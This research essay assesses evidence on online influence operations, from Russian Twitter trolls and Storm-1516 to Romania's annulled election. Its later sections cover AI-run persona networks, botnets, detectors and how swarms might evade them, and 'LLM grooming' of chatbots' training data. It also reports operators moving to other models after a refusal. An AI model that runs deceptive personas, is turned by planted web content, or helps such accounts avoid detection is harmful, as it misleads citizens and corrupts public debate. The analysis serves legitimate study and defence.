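The best evidence on the 2016 US election comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). A polling firm surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected every tweet from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign operations. The data show which posts could have appeared in someone's timeline, but not which ones the person read.

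About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian tweet in their timelines over eight months, which suggests that some 32 million Americans did. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of these appearances, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian tweets in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline had about 4 Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 tweets from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian tweets came through retweets by ordinary users.

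Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, changed their general ideology, or came to see the two candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were tiny, averaging 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

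For votes, the researchers estimated that exposure had reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain. They compared this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they called his closest, but Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer. Clinton would have become president by winning all three states. Their scale also counts a switch from Clinton to Trump as one, although each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes.

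Even with this correction, the results don't support the idea that the tweets decided the election. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If users were as likely to vote as other people, and the effect didn't spread beyond them, a 0.78-point gain among users would mean that about 0.16% of all voters switched, changing the margin by 0.33 points. That might have been enough in Michigan, where Trump won by about 0.2 points, but not in Wisconsin. The 0.78-point gain is also the top of the interval, and the estimate itself is in the opposite direction.

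The study provides weaker evidence about the effects of heavy exposure, because so few people were heavily exposed. It also covers only Twitter, so it doesn't test the effect of Facebook posts or of the Democratic emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

In October and November 2017, a quieter period after Twitter had suspended many of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They tested whether interacting with the agency's accounts, either directly (such as by liking one of their tweets) or indirectly (such as by following someone who mentioned them), affected six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and which political accounts people followed. They found no significant effect on any of them.

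However, only 44 people interacted with a Russian account for the first time between the two surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 who never had. The formula above gives a standard error of about 0.15, so the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. In a second analysis, Bail and colleagues used older survey data going back to February 2016, which raised the number of exposed people to 213 and lowered the detectable effect to about 0.2 standard deviations. This analysis covered only one outcome, ideology, and they again found no significant effect.

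The comparison group may also have included people who had seen troll posts. Twitter had deleted retweets of the trolls' posts, so Bail and colleagues couldn't identify people who saw one only because a friend had retweeted it. They thought this was unlikely to matter, but in the 2016 data people saw troll posts mainly through retweets. If many people in the comparison group had seen troll posts too, any real effect would have looked smaller than it was.

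| | Eady and colleagues | Bail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2016 | October to November 2017 |
| People in the main analysis | 1,496 | 1,150 |
| Exposure | 63% had a Russian tweet in their timeline, but about 15 people had most of them | 44 interacted with a Russian account for the first time |
| Result | No meaningful link with attitudes or votes | No significant effect on six outcomes |
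| Effects it could have missed | Up to 0.2 standard deviations for most attitudes, and up to 0.78 points in users' votes | Up to about 0.4 standard deviations |

The two Twitter studies would probably have found no effect from ordinary political advertising either. Eady and colleagues cite a large American field experiment in which targeted adverts moved opinions on immigration and gay and transgender rights by about 0.01 standard deviations, and an analysis of 59 experiments that put the effect of campaign adverts on vote choice at about 0.7 percentage points. The Twitter studies are good evidence that Russian trolls didn't transform the views of the people they reached, but they can't rule out that the trolls were about as persuasive as a typical campaign advert. However, campaigns show their adverts to undecided voters in swing states, while the trolls' largest audience was people who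 already supported Trump.

### Polls, bets and Russian holidays

Other researchers have reported much larger effects by comparing the total activity of bots or trolls with polls and votes. In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Ruck and colleagues found that Trump's poll numbers tended to rise after weeks when people retweeted the Russian accounts more often. Every 25,000 extra retweets predicted a gain of about one point a week later. The polls didn't predict later retweets, which seems to suggest that the increase in retweets came first.

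But troll activity and the polls could both have been responding to the news. When Clinton stumbled while leaving a ceremony on 11 September 2016, Twitter users could react within minutes, while pollsters needed days to interview people and publish the results. Troll activity would therefore rise before the polls moved even if it had no effect on them. The size of the supposed effect is also hard to believe. One per cent of the 137 million people who voted is 1.37 million, so each additional retweet would have had to win over about 55 voters.

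In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera studied bots regardless of who ran them. They found that bots affected how much real people tweeted about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election, mainly when the bots' message fitted what those people already believed. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that bots could account for up to 1.76 percentage points of the Leave vote and 3.23 percentage points of Trump's. The inference from tweets to votes is weak, because Trump's supporters both tweeted and voted for him, so the two would be correlated even if the tweets persuaded nobody. The result also depends on having identified the bots correctly.

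A better approach is to find something that changes troll activity but has nothing to do with American politics. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian public holidays, when the Russian accounts' English-language tweeting fell by about 35%. On those days, the Republicans' chance of winning the 2016 election fell by about 0.9 percentage points on PredictIt, an American betting market, and the Democrats' rose by a similar amount. American holidays had no such effect.

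This avoids the main problem with the poll study, since the date of Russia's Victory Day doesn't depend on American news. It also captures Russian activity on other platforms, which would presumably have dropped too. Almond and colleagues suggest that if the Republicans lost about a point because a third of the trolling stopped, they might have lost about three if all of it had stopped.

There are good reasons to doubt this result, which rests on just 15 holidays, so a few coincidences could produce it. In 2016, Defender of the Fatherland Day coincided with Nevada's Republican caucuses, International Women's Day with the Michigan primary, and Russia Day with the Orlando nightclub shooting. Betting odds are also traders' forecasts, and one quiet day among hundreds should hardly change a sensible forecast of who will win in November. Voters persuaded by trolls wouldn't have changed their minds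 for a day and then changed them back. A brief dip would make more sense if the trolls affected traders' mood, which is a much smaller effect than influencing an election. Almond and colleagues found no effect on early odds for the 2020 election or on the general mood of English-language tweets.

### The Bugatti and the yacht

An operation may not need to persuade anyone if it can change what people talk about, which communication researchers call agenda setting. Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured this in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026) for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories through websites and influencers to hide where they came from. They chose 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 that accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife of buying luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti sports car.

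Most of the stories had a telltale word. Almost nobody mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti in the same post before 1 July 2024, when that story appeared, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word. For each story, the researchers calculated

narrative share = posts mentioning both Zelenskyy and the telltale words / all posts mentioning Zelenskyy

on X for the four weeks before the story appeared, the week beginning that day, and the four weeks after. They then averaged the change across the 11 stories. They did the same with worldwide Google searches. They also had a language model read 40,000 randomly chosen posts about Zelenskyy and pick out those that accused him of corruption or implied it, whatever words they used.

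| | Posts on X with the telltale words | Posts on X alleging corruption | Google searches with the telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the story | Almost 0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in the first week | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 (not significant) | −0.6 | +0.8 |

For a week, about one in every 13 X posts about Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, was about a story Russian operatives had made up. Users posted about him roughly 75,000 times a day on average, so each story could account for some 40,000 posts. The one-in-13 figure is uncertain because it is an average over only 11 stories, and a 95% interval would run from about 4 to 11 percentage points.

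The telltale words make this unusually good evidence of cause and effect, because no other event would have made thousands of people connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti. The evidence from posts about corruption is weaker. If the operators released stories when Ukraine was already in the news for corruption, or when Congress was debating aid, some of the rise would have happened anyway. Still, posts about corruption increased nearly as much as posts with the telltale words, which suggests that the stories added to talk of corruption instead of replacing other allegations.

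Two people checked the language model's labels on 299 of the posts. They agreed with 87% of its corruption labels, but it had missed 42% of the posts that they judged to allege corruption. The true level of corruption talk was therefore probably higher than 10%. These errors wouldn't create a false increase unless the model was better at recognising Storm-1516's stories than other accusations, which is possible.

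Warren and colleagues point out that the campaign made up for the short life of each story by releasing more. They estimate that, averaged over the full 78 weeks, corruption allegations took up about 10% more of the conversation than they otherwise would have. They also suggest that if the operation's other stories did equally well, it had a sustained influence over 7% to 10% of the discussion of its targets. This is much more speculative, because the 11 stories made up only 17% of the operation's known output in the period, and tales of yachts and sports cars may have been among its catchiest. Researchers are also less likely to discover a story that nobody repeats. Meduza reports that Storm-1516 produced stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier, but attention won't necessarily double as a result.

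Storm-1516 relies mainly on influencers, and VIGINUM found no widespread use of bot networks to promote its stories, so these results don't show that bots work. Warren and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots, and found similar or stronger results. This would not have removed bots with many followers, but the rise in Google searches suggests that many real people had heard the stories.

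### Does talk amount to influence?

The counts measure attention, which people also give to stories they don't believe. A post that mocks the Bugatti story still contains the word "Bugatti", and someone who searches for "Zelensky yacht" may be checking whether the yacht exists. In Jackson and Hendrix's interview, Darren Linvill said the operation had won a share of conversation that "any marketing company would be proud of". That share doesn't measure whether the operation changed anyone's beliefs or votes.

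Warren and colleagues have two arguments for why talk matters. The first is about the Twitter studies, which compared people who had seen Russian posts with people who hadn't. If a laundered story spreads widely enough, people who hadn't seen the posts will also hear it from a friend or politician. Both groups may then change by the same amount, and the comparison will show no effect. This is a real weakness of such studies, but the argument is better as a criticism of them than as evidence of an effect, because a story that changed nobody would give the same result.

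The second argument is that politicians may mistake online talk for public opinion. Research on Twitter has found that American legislators tend to follow the issues the public discusses, especially those their own supporters discuss. If many posts call Zelenskyy corrupt, a member of Congress might conclude that voters want to stop funding Ukraine, even if no voter has changed his mind.

The evidence for this last step is thin. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, shared the yacht story and called aid to Ukraine a "corrupt money scheme", but she had opposed the aid long before the story existed. Republican voters' support for Ukraine fell over the period while Democrats' didn't. The stories could have contributed to that, or Republicans could have been following Trump. In April 2024, after months of delay, Congress approved about $61 billion in aid connected with the war.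 The stories could have prolonged the delay or made no difference. To find out, researchers would need evidence from inside congressional offices about what members thought their voters believed, and why.

Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly. Posts alleging corruption still outnumbered posts rebutting it by more than 27 to 1, which Warren and colleagues take as a sign that fact-checking is weak. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the allegations had nothing to do with Storm-1516's inventions, and a fact-check of a made-up story about a yacht can't be expected to answer them. Still, the fact-checks didn't stop the stories from taking up a large part of the conversation for a week.

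### Bots and the agenda in Ohio

The University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment* (2026) describes a study of the 2022 midterm elections in Ohio. The university's researchers found that social bots "significantly shaped" the election agenda by amplifying campaign messages, increasing negative sentiment and influencing which issues got attention.

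The Ohio result resembles the Storm-1516 result, but it also depends on telling bots from people. Warren and colleagues didn't have to do that, because they could trace a story to its source by its telltale word. Bot detectors often flag real people. If that happened in Ohio, some of the "bots" that raised an issue before everyone else were probably keen local activists, who tend to post a lot and notice issues early, and the finding would then be that activists influence elections.

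Even if every account is labeled correctly, the order of events can be misleading about cause, as it was with troll activity and polls. Campaign staff, bots and voters may all start talking about inflation in the same week because new price figures have just come out.

Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, tried to deal with this for stories that circulated before the 2017 French presidential election, including one about offshore accounts. They used a statistical model to predict how many tweets about a story each user would send if a particular account had been one of its sources, and how many if it hadn't. They took the average difference as that account's contribution to the story's spread. The model accounted for each user's popularity and community. But nobody can observe the same network with and without an account,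 so the estimate depends on the model. If two users share a dislike of Emmanuel Macron that the model doesn't capture, it may wrongly attribute one user's tweets to the other's influence. Like the Storm-1516 study, this one measures how much people talked and doesn't show whether their beliefs changed.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, partly because of alleged online manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending.

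The court relied heavily on intelligence documents that the president had declassified that week. The documents said that a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of the accounts dated from 2016 and had done little until then. The documents also said that one supporter had paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu. They described Russia's wider hostile activity against Romania and said the campaign's methods resembled Russia's, but they included no evidence that Russia had run the accounts.

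In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the suspicious influencer campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos then named Georgescu. So part of what had looked like a foreign operation began as a domestic party's advertising, although somebody may have hijacked it. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of a hybrid campaign that included online disinformation, and sent Georgescu for trial. He denies the main charge, which concerns an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, and a conviction wouldn't show that TikTok accounts had won him votes.

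The evidence that somebody manipulated TikTok is fairly strong. The evidence the authorities have published that Russia directed it is weaker, and the evidence about its effect on the vote is weaker still. Georgescu's result was far above his poll numbers, so either many people decided late or the polls were badly wrong. Late deciders could have been responding to fake accounts, paid influencers, videos that real supporters shared, or anger at the main parties. To separate these causes, researchers would need TikTok's records of who watched what, linked to how those people voted, and a group of similar voters who hadn't seen the campaign.

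The rerun in May 2025 doesn't settle the matter either. The authorities had barred Georgescu, and George Simion, a nationalist whom he backed, won about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. This shows large genuine demand for such a candidate. But some of Simion's voters may have been protesting against the annulment, so his result doesn't measure how Georgescu would have done without TikTok.

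A court may have to act before anyone can do this research. If a candidate broke the rules on funding, it can annul the election without knowing how many votes this gained him. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone and noted how hard it is to prove the effect of an online campaign.

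The clearest consequence of the TikTok campaign was the annulment, which came from the official response to the accounts. Similarly, Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

### Wars and smaller languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English-language posts, mostly on Twitter or X and mostly about American politics. *Disinformation* is a summary by CREST, a British research centre, of an October 2025 talk by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro. It concludes that there is little direct evidence of effects anywhere and that operations in conflicts are "almost completely unstudied". Shapiro also argued that direct exposure in the United States is so small that any effect must come by some other route, which is consistent with the case for studying laundered stories.

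The American results may be a poor guide to a war. An American voter in 2016 had a settled party loyalty and saw dozens of posts from news media and politicians for every one from a Russian troll. A family in El Fasher deciding whether to flee may have had no reliable news at all, and a false report that a road was safe could have mattered within hours. A survey of attitudes wouldn't detect that kind of effect, even if somebody could carry one out. According to CREST, research on persuasion suggests that small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues. Foreign audiences may know as little about a distant war as about an obscure issue, so they might be easier to influence than the people living through it.

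The same number of posts can make up far more of the conversation in a smaller language. A thousand extra posts a day would have been about 1% of the discussion of Zelenskyy on X, but they would be a third of the discussion of a subject that normally gets 2,000 posts a day. DFRLab reports that Storm-1516's stories about Armenia, some of them published on a cluster of Armenian-language websites, reached millions of social media users. Armenia has only about three million people, so much of that audience was probably abroad. Researchers could use the telltale-word method to measure how much Armenians talked about the stories. They would need to take more care than in English, because Armenian nouns change their endings and many people write the language in Latin or Russian letters online.

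## What changes when language models write and run the accounts?

Most of the operations researchers have measured relied on people to write the posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reports that a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at its 2016 peak. A language model can write 1,000 short posts in minutes, so producing text need no longer be a major cost. How much else changes depends on how much of the work operators hand over to the model.

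| What the model does | Observed so far | Still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for people, who decide what to do with it | Common in state and commercial operations since 2023 | That cheaper text brings a larger audience |
| Runs individual accounts, choosing when to reply or like as well as what to write | A few cases, including a commercial service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 | Accounts that win real users' trust over years with hardly any staff |
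| Plans across many accounts, which share information and change tactics together | Experiments and simulations | Such networks at work in real politics, and their effects |

Real operations don't always fit one row. RT's 2024 bot farm, for example, automated liking and sharing while people still picked the scenarios.

### A fake newspaper switches to AI

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and helped to spread the false story about Zelenskyy's yachts. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the Russian operation behind the site copied articles from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. After that date, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state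 media. The operators revealed this by publishing notes that the model had left in the text, including one explaining that the article favoured Republicans and Trump. Other notes showed that the model had also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

The site increased its daily output to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the period before AI, and covered a wider range of topics. To check whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claims. The AI-written ones were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

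Wack and colleagues compared the AI-assisted articles with copied ones, not with propaganda the operators had written themselves. Copying already took very little effort, so AI's main contribution may have been to let the operators put their own slant on mainstream news. The researchers can't rule out that something else changed at the site that September, such as its staffing, and ten articles from each period is a small sample. They also didn't measure how many people read the site. Its ordinary news was probably there to make the invented stories look as though they came from a real newspaper, which doesn't take many regular readers.

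### What AI companies see

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, which outsiders usually can't. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America, which the company named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. Category Five means that a celebrity or prominent politician has repeated the content.

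The most far-reaching operation OpenAI has disrupted depended heavily on the work of real people. Its Russian operators controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called "Mia Clark", and recruited people in Latin America to do its research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, and that much of what the centre published seems to have been their own original work. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to help with some fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material.

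The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of journalists who didn't exist. This is another case of narrative laundering, and AI makes it easier to produce articles for each invented journalist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts promoting a front organisation called the International Burke Institute, a self-styled "expert community".

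Operators of the Chinese accounts behind the data-centre posts also used ChatGPT for routine tasks, such as writing code to log in to several platforms and manage activity there, and tidying lists of usernames and links, OpenAI reported in June. In February, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But a refusal doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators sometimes use different models for different parts of the work.

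Google reported in January 2025 that people running information operations used its Gemini model for research, translation, and drafting messages and personas, and that Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use. Microsoft said it had identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. Neither company's figure measures how many people saw the content.

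Each company sees only what people do with its own models. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer won't appear in any of these reports. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and some of their evidence of success comes from operators' reports to their own bosses, which operators have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Accounts that hold conversations

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of Twitter accounts that used a language model to write posts and reply to people. The researchers searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 9,112 accounts, most of which probably belonged to people joking about or quoting ChatGPT. But some kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, one of them called fox8.news. By following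 those links, the researchers identified 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet.

The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies, and their activity was 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% retweets or quotes. ChatGPT apparently wrote the text, but Yang and Menczer suspect that fixed rules, rather than the model, decided which actions each account took and how often. The average account had only 74 followers, some of which were other fox8 accounts.

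A commercial service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude decided what each persona should write and when it should comment, like or share. Anthropic reported that the personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of their content had gone viral. The personas were meant to last, so going viral doesn't seem to have been the aim.

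Yang and Menczer caught the fox8 network because its operator carelessly published the model's refusals. A filter for a few stock phrases would have blocked them, so other networks may have gone unnoticed at the time.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI-written comments could change people's minds. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

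The researchers compared three versions of the model's comments. One version received only the original post. For another, a second model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, so that the comment could appeal to that particular person. The third imitated comments that had previously done well on the forum. In a draft summary of the results, the researchers gave these figures:

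| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model using personal details | 18% |
| Model using only the post | 17% |
| Model imitating successful comments | 9% |
| Average for human users | 3% |

The human average is easy to beat because it includes people who replied hastily. But the researchers also compared the accounts with individual users, and the personalised version ranked in about the top 1%. They said nobody on the forum had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

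These results are impressive, but they don't show that AI accounts can change minds everywhere online. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, and a delta records what someone said in a conversation, not what they still believed a month later. Some comments also had an unfair advantage over honest human ones, since an account posing as a trauma counsellor could cite made-up patients. Using readers' personal details barely helped, which is a reason to doubt that such accounts persuade people by tailoring messages to them. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment before posting it, so the experiment tested AI drafting under human supervision rather than autonomous accounts.

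None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic and that the subject was important enough to justify proceeding without it. In their instructions to the model, they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging. It had also advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

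When the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in spring 2025, the moderators complained to the university and informed the users. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving anyone. That is a good way to compare arguments, but it can't show whether people in a live discussion will notice a fake participant. By not publishing, the team respected the people who never consented, but also left outsiders without the data needed to check the result.

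### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, argue that the next step is a network of AI agents that needs very little human direction. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
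- adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's responses,
- need minimal human oversight, and
- can operate across platforms.

They give five reasons why such a swarm could outperform older botnets. One operator could direct thousands of personas, which would coordinate among themselves instead of waiting for instructions. The agents could map a social network, find receptive communities and join them. They could imitate people well enough to escape detectors that look for similar accounts. They could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked. Because software doesn't need rest or wages, they could stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk.

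The main harm Schroeder and colleagues predict from swarms begins with a false consensus. Suppose a claim appears in a parents' group, a football forum and a local news page, worded differently each time and posted by people who seem to have nothing in common. A reader who sees all three posts will reasonably give the claim more weight than if one person had repeated it three times. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so many will adopt the claim and repeat it, and their sincere posts will add to the apparent agreement. A swarm could use the same method to spread doubts about courts or election officials until the public accepted "emergency" measures such as postponing a vote. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics, and they worry that people who know about swarms will stop trusting strangers online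 and retreat to private groups.

These claims are conditional, and each step could fail. Ferrara found that state campaigns mostly followed scripts. This is good evidence that those operations rarely adapted, but it is a poor guide to what cheap software will make possible.

A more serious difficulty is that a swarm may get too little feedback to learn from. Suppose 1% of viewers like one version of a post and 1.2% like another. An operator would need about 43,000 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All 1,140 fox8 accounts together had roughly 84,000 followers, counting duplicates, so a single test would have required nearly every follower to see a post. Larger differences can be detected with fewer views, and a language model can also learn from what people write in their replies. Still, a network with a small audience can't run the "millions" of small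 tests that Schroeder and colleagues envisage.

They also suggest that AI could overcome the limits of human labour, citing the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions. It isn't clear that labour was the problem, since even professional campaign adverts barely move opinions. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make voters more attentive or easier to persuade. Harassment is a more worrying use, because a hundred abusive accounts that answer back would be harder to ignore than a hundred that paste the same insult.

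So far, nobody has shown that swarms are widely used. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), an October paper about risks in Africa, reports "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. It isn't an independent check on the *Science* article, because the two share a lead author, but the admission is more convincing from someone who has warned about swarms. Evidence may also be lacking because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to detect.

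The October paper also defines a swarm more strictly. It proposes four levels: AI-assisted writing, coordinated personas that people still direct, campaigns in which agents adapt with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. A large volume of AI-written posts doesn't count as a swarm, and neither does a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. Fox8 would be at the second level at most.

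Schroeder and colleagues now regard mixed teams of people and AI as the more immediate risk. A model can translate, summarise and produce variations, while people supply local knowledge, trusted accounts and judgement. This division of labour matters most in languages that models handle badly. A model that makes cultural mistakes in a less widely used African language will produce unconvincing personas, but platforms' detection software has the same weakness. An operator can hire a local speaker to correct the posts, whereas a platform would need local speakers for every language at once.

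### Can people or software recognise them?

Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer on the fox8 accounts, and it identified almost none of them as bots. They then tried OpenAI's detector for AI-written text, which scored each account's tweets. On an even mix of fox8 and human accounts, a cut-off score separated the two groups fairly well. But the same cut-off flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector did especially badly on very short tweets, giving high scores to "thank you" and "amen".

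Newer detectors do better on the same accounts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined information from an account's profile, its pattern of activity and the text of its tweets. They tested the detector on the fox8 data and on a second set of bots from a simulated network. They also tested each kind of information alone:

| Information used | Accuracy on fox8 data | Accuracy on simulated network |
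|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Pattern of tweets, replies and retweets only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores for the tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The detector did at least as well without using anything the accounts had posted, so it may have learned what one operator's profiles looked like rather than how to recognise a language model. The fox8 profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, and the human accounts in that dataset came from studies years before ChatGPT existed, so the detector could have learned many differences unrelated to AI. Another network's profiles could look quite different. The tests also covered only English-language accounts.

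Coordination may be a more durable clue. A pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as a pair from a comparison group of accounts that had also tweeted about AI. Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms will learn to hide such patterns, which would matter more than better prose.

La Gatta et al. tested how well people could spot bots that adapt. They recruited 225 Americans to use a social network built for the study for five days, although only 86 took an active part. The network also contained 80 bots, which had learned by trial and error to promote opinions on subjects such as a wealth tax without getting suspended. The bots had learned whom to follow, what to like and when to post, but La Gatta et al. don't describe language models as running them.

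Participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots. When the researchers pooled the reports, accuracy was 58.4%, rising to 64.5% when they gave more weight to people with a better record. The published error rates imply that this test covered the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The weighted reports identified about half of the bots, and a third of the accounts they flagged were people. To weight reports this way, a platform would have to do its own checks to find out who had been right. Participants didn't get better at spotting bots over the five days, but nobody told them whether their reports were correct.

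Detectors trained on older datasets did even worse, with a best accuracy of 55.8%. After the researchers retrained them on some of the experiment's own accounts, a combination of detectors reached 77.7%, and adding the human reports raised this to 79.5%. The higher figures assume that a platform has already identified part of a campaign, so they don't measure its chance of noticing a new campaign.

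*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, a four-week contest in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities built AI-driven bots to influence a fictional election. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens, also run by language models. The teams' bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of the platform's content. Each team could have up to 40 bots, so the bots averaged at least 58 posts each per day.

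Of the 69 people who answered, 27% said they had difficulty distinguishing the game's own characters from rival teams' bots, and another 32% gave a neutral answer. The paper counts both groups when it states that 59% were unable to tell them apart, which overstates the result. Respondents were also rating their own ability, not taking a test. Since both the characters and the bots were AI, the answers don't show whether people can tell AI from human beings.

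The game is more informative about incentives. Several students said they had planned subtle, coherent campaigns but switched to spam when they realised the scoring rewarded volume. Half of those surveyed afterwards said building a bot had been easy, although most of them already knew how to program. Taking part didn't make them more confident about spotting bots, and it made them feel less guilty about spreading misinformation.

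### Writing for chatbots instead of people

Some operations may now be trying to influence chatbots' answers. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. By one widely quoted estimate, it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the sites duplicate the same articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. Researchers call this tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

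Flooding the web with articles could affect a chatbot in two ways. A company might train a new model on the articles, making it more likely to repeat their claims. This would take months, and the company might filter the articles out first. Or a chatbot might search the web while answering a question, find one of the articles and summarise it. That could happen within hours of publication, without any change to the model.

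There is some evidence that the training route can work. The October paper cites Waight and colleagues (2026), who found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train language models. When they trained open models further on this material, the models became more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. But much of that material comes from a state's ordinary control of its press, which is different from setting up hundreds of websites so that crawlers will collect their text.

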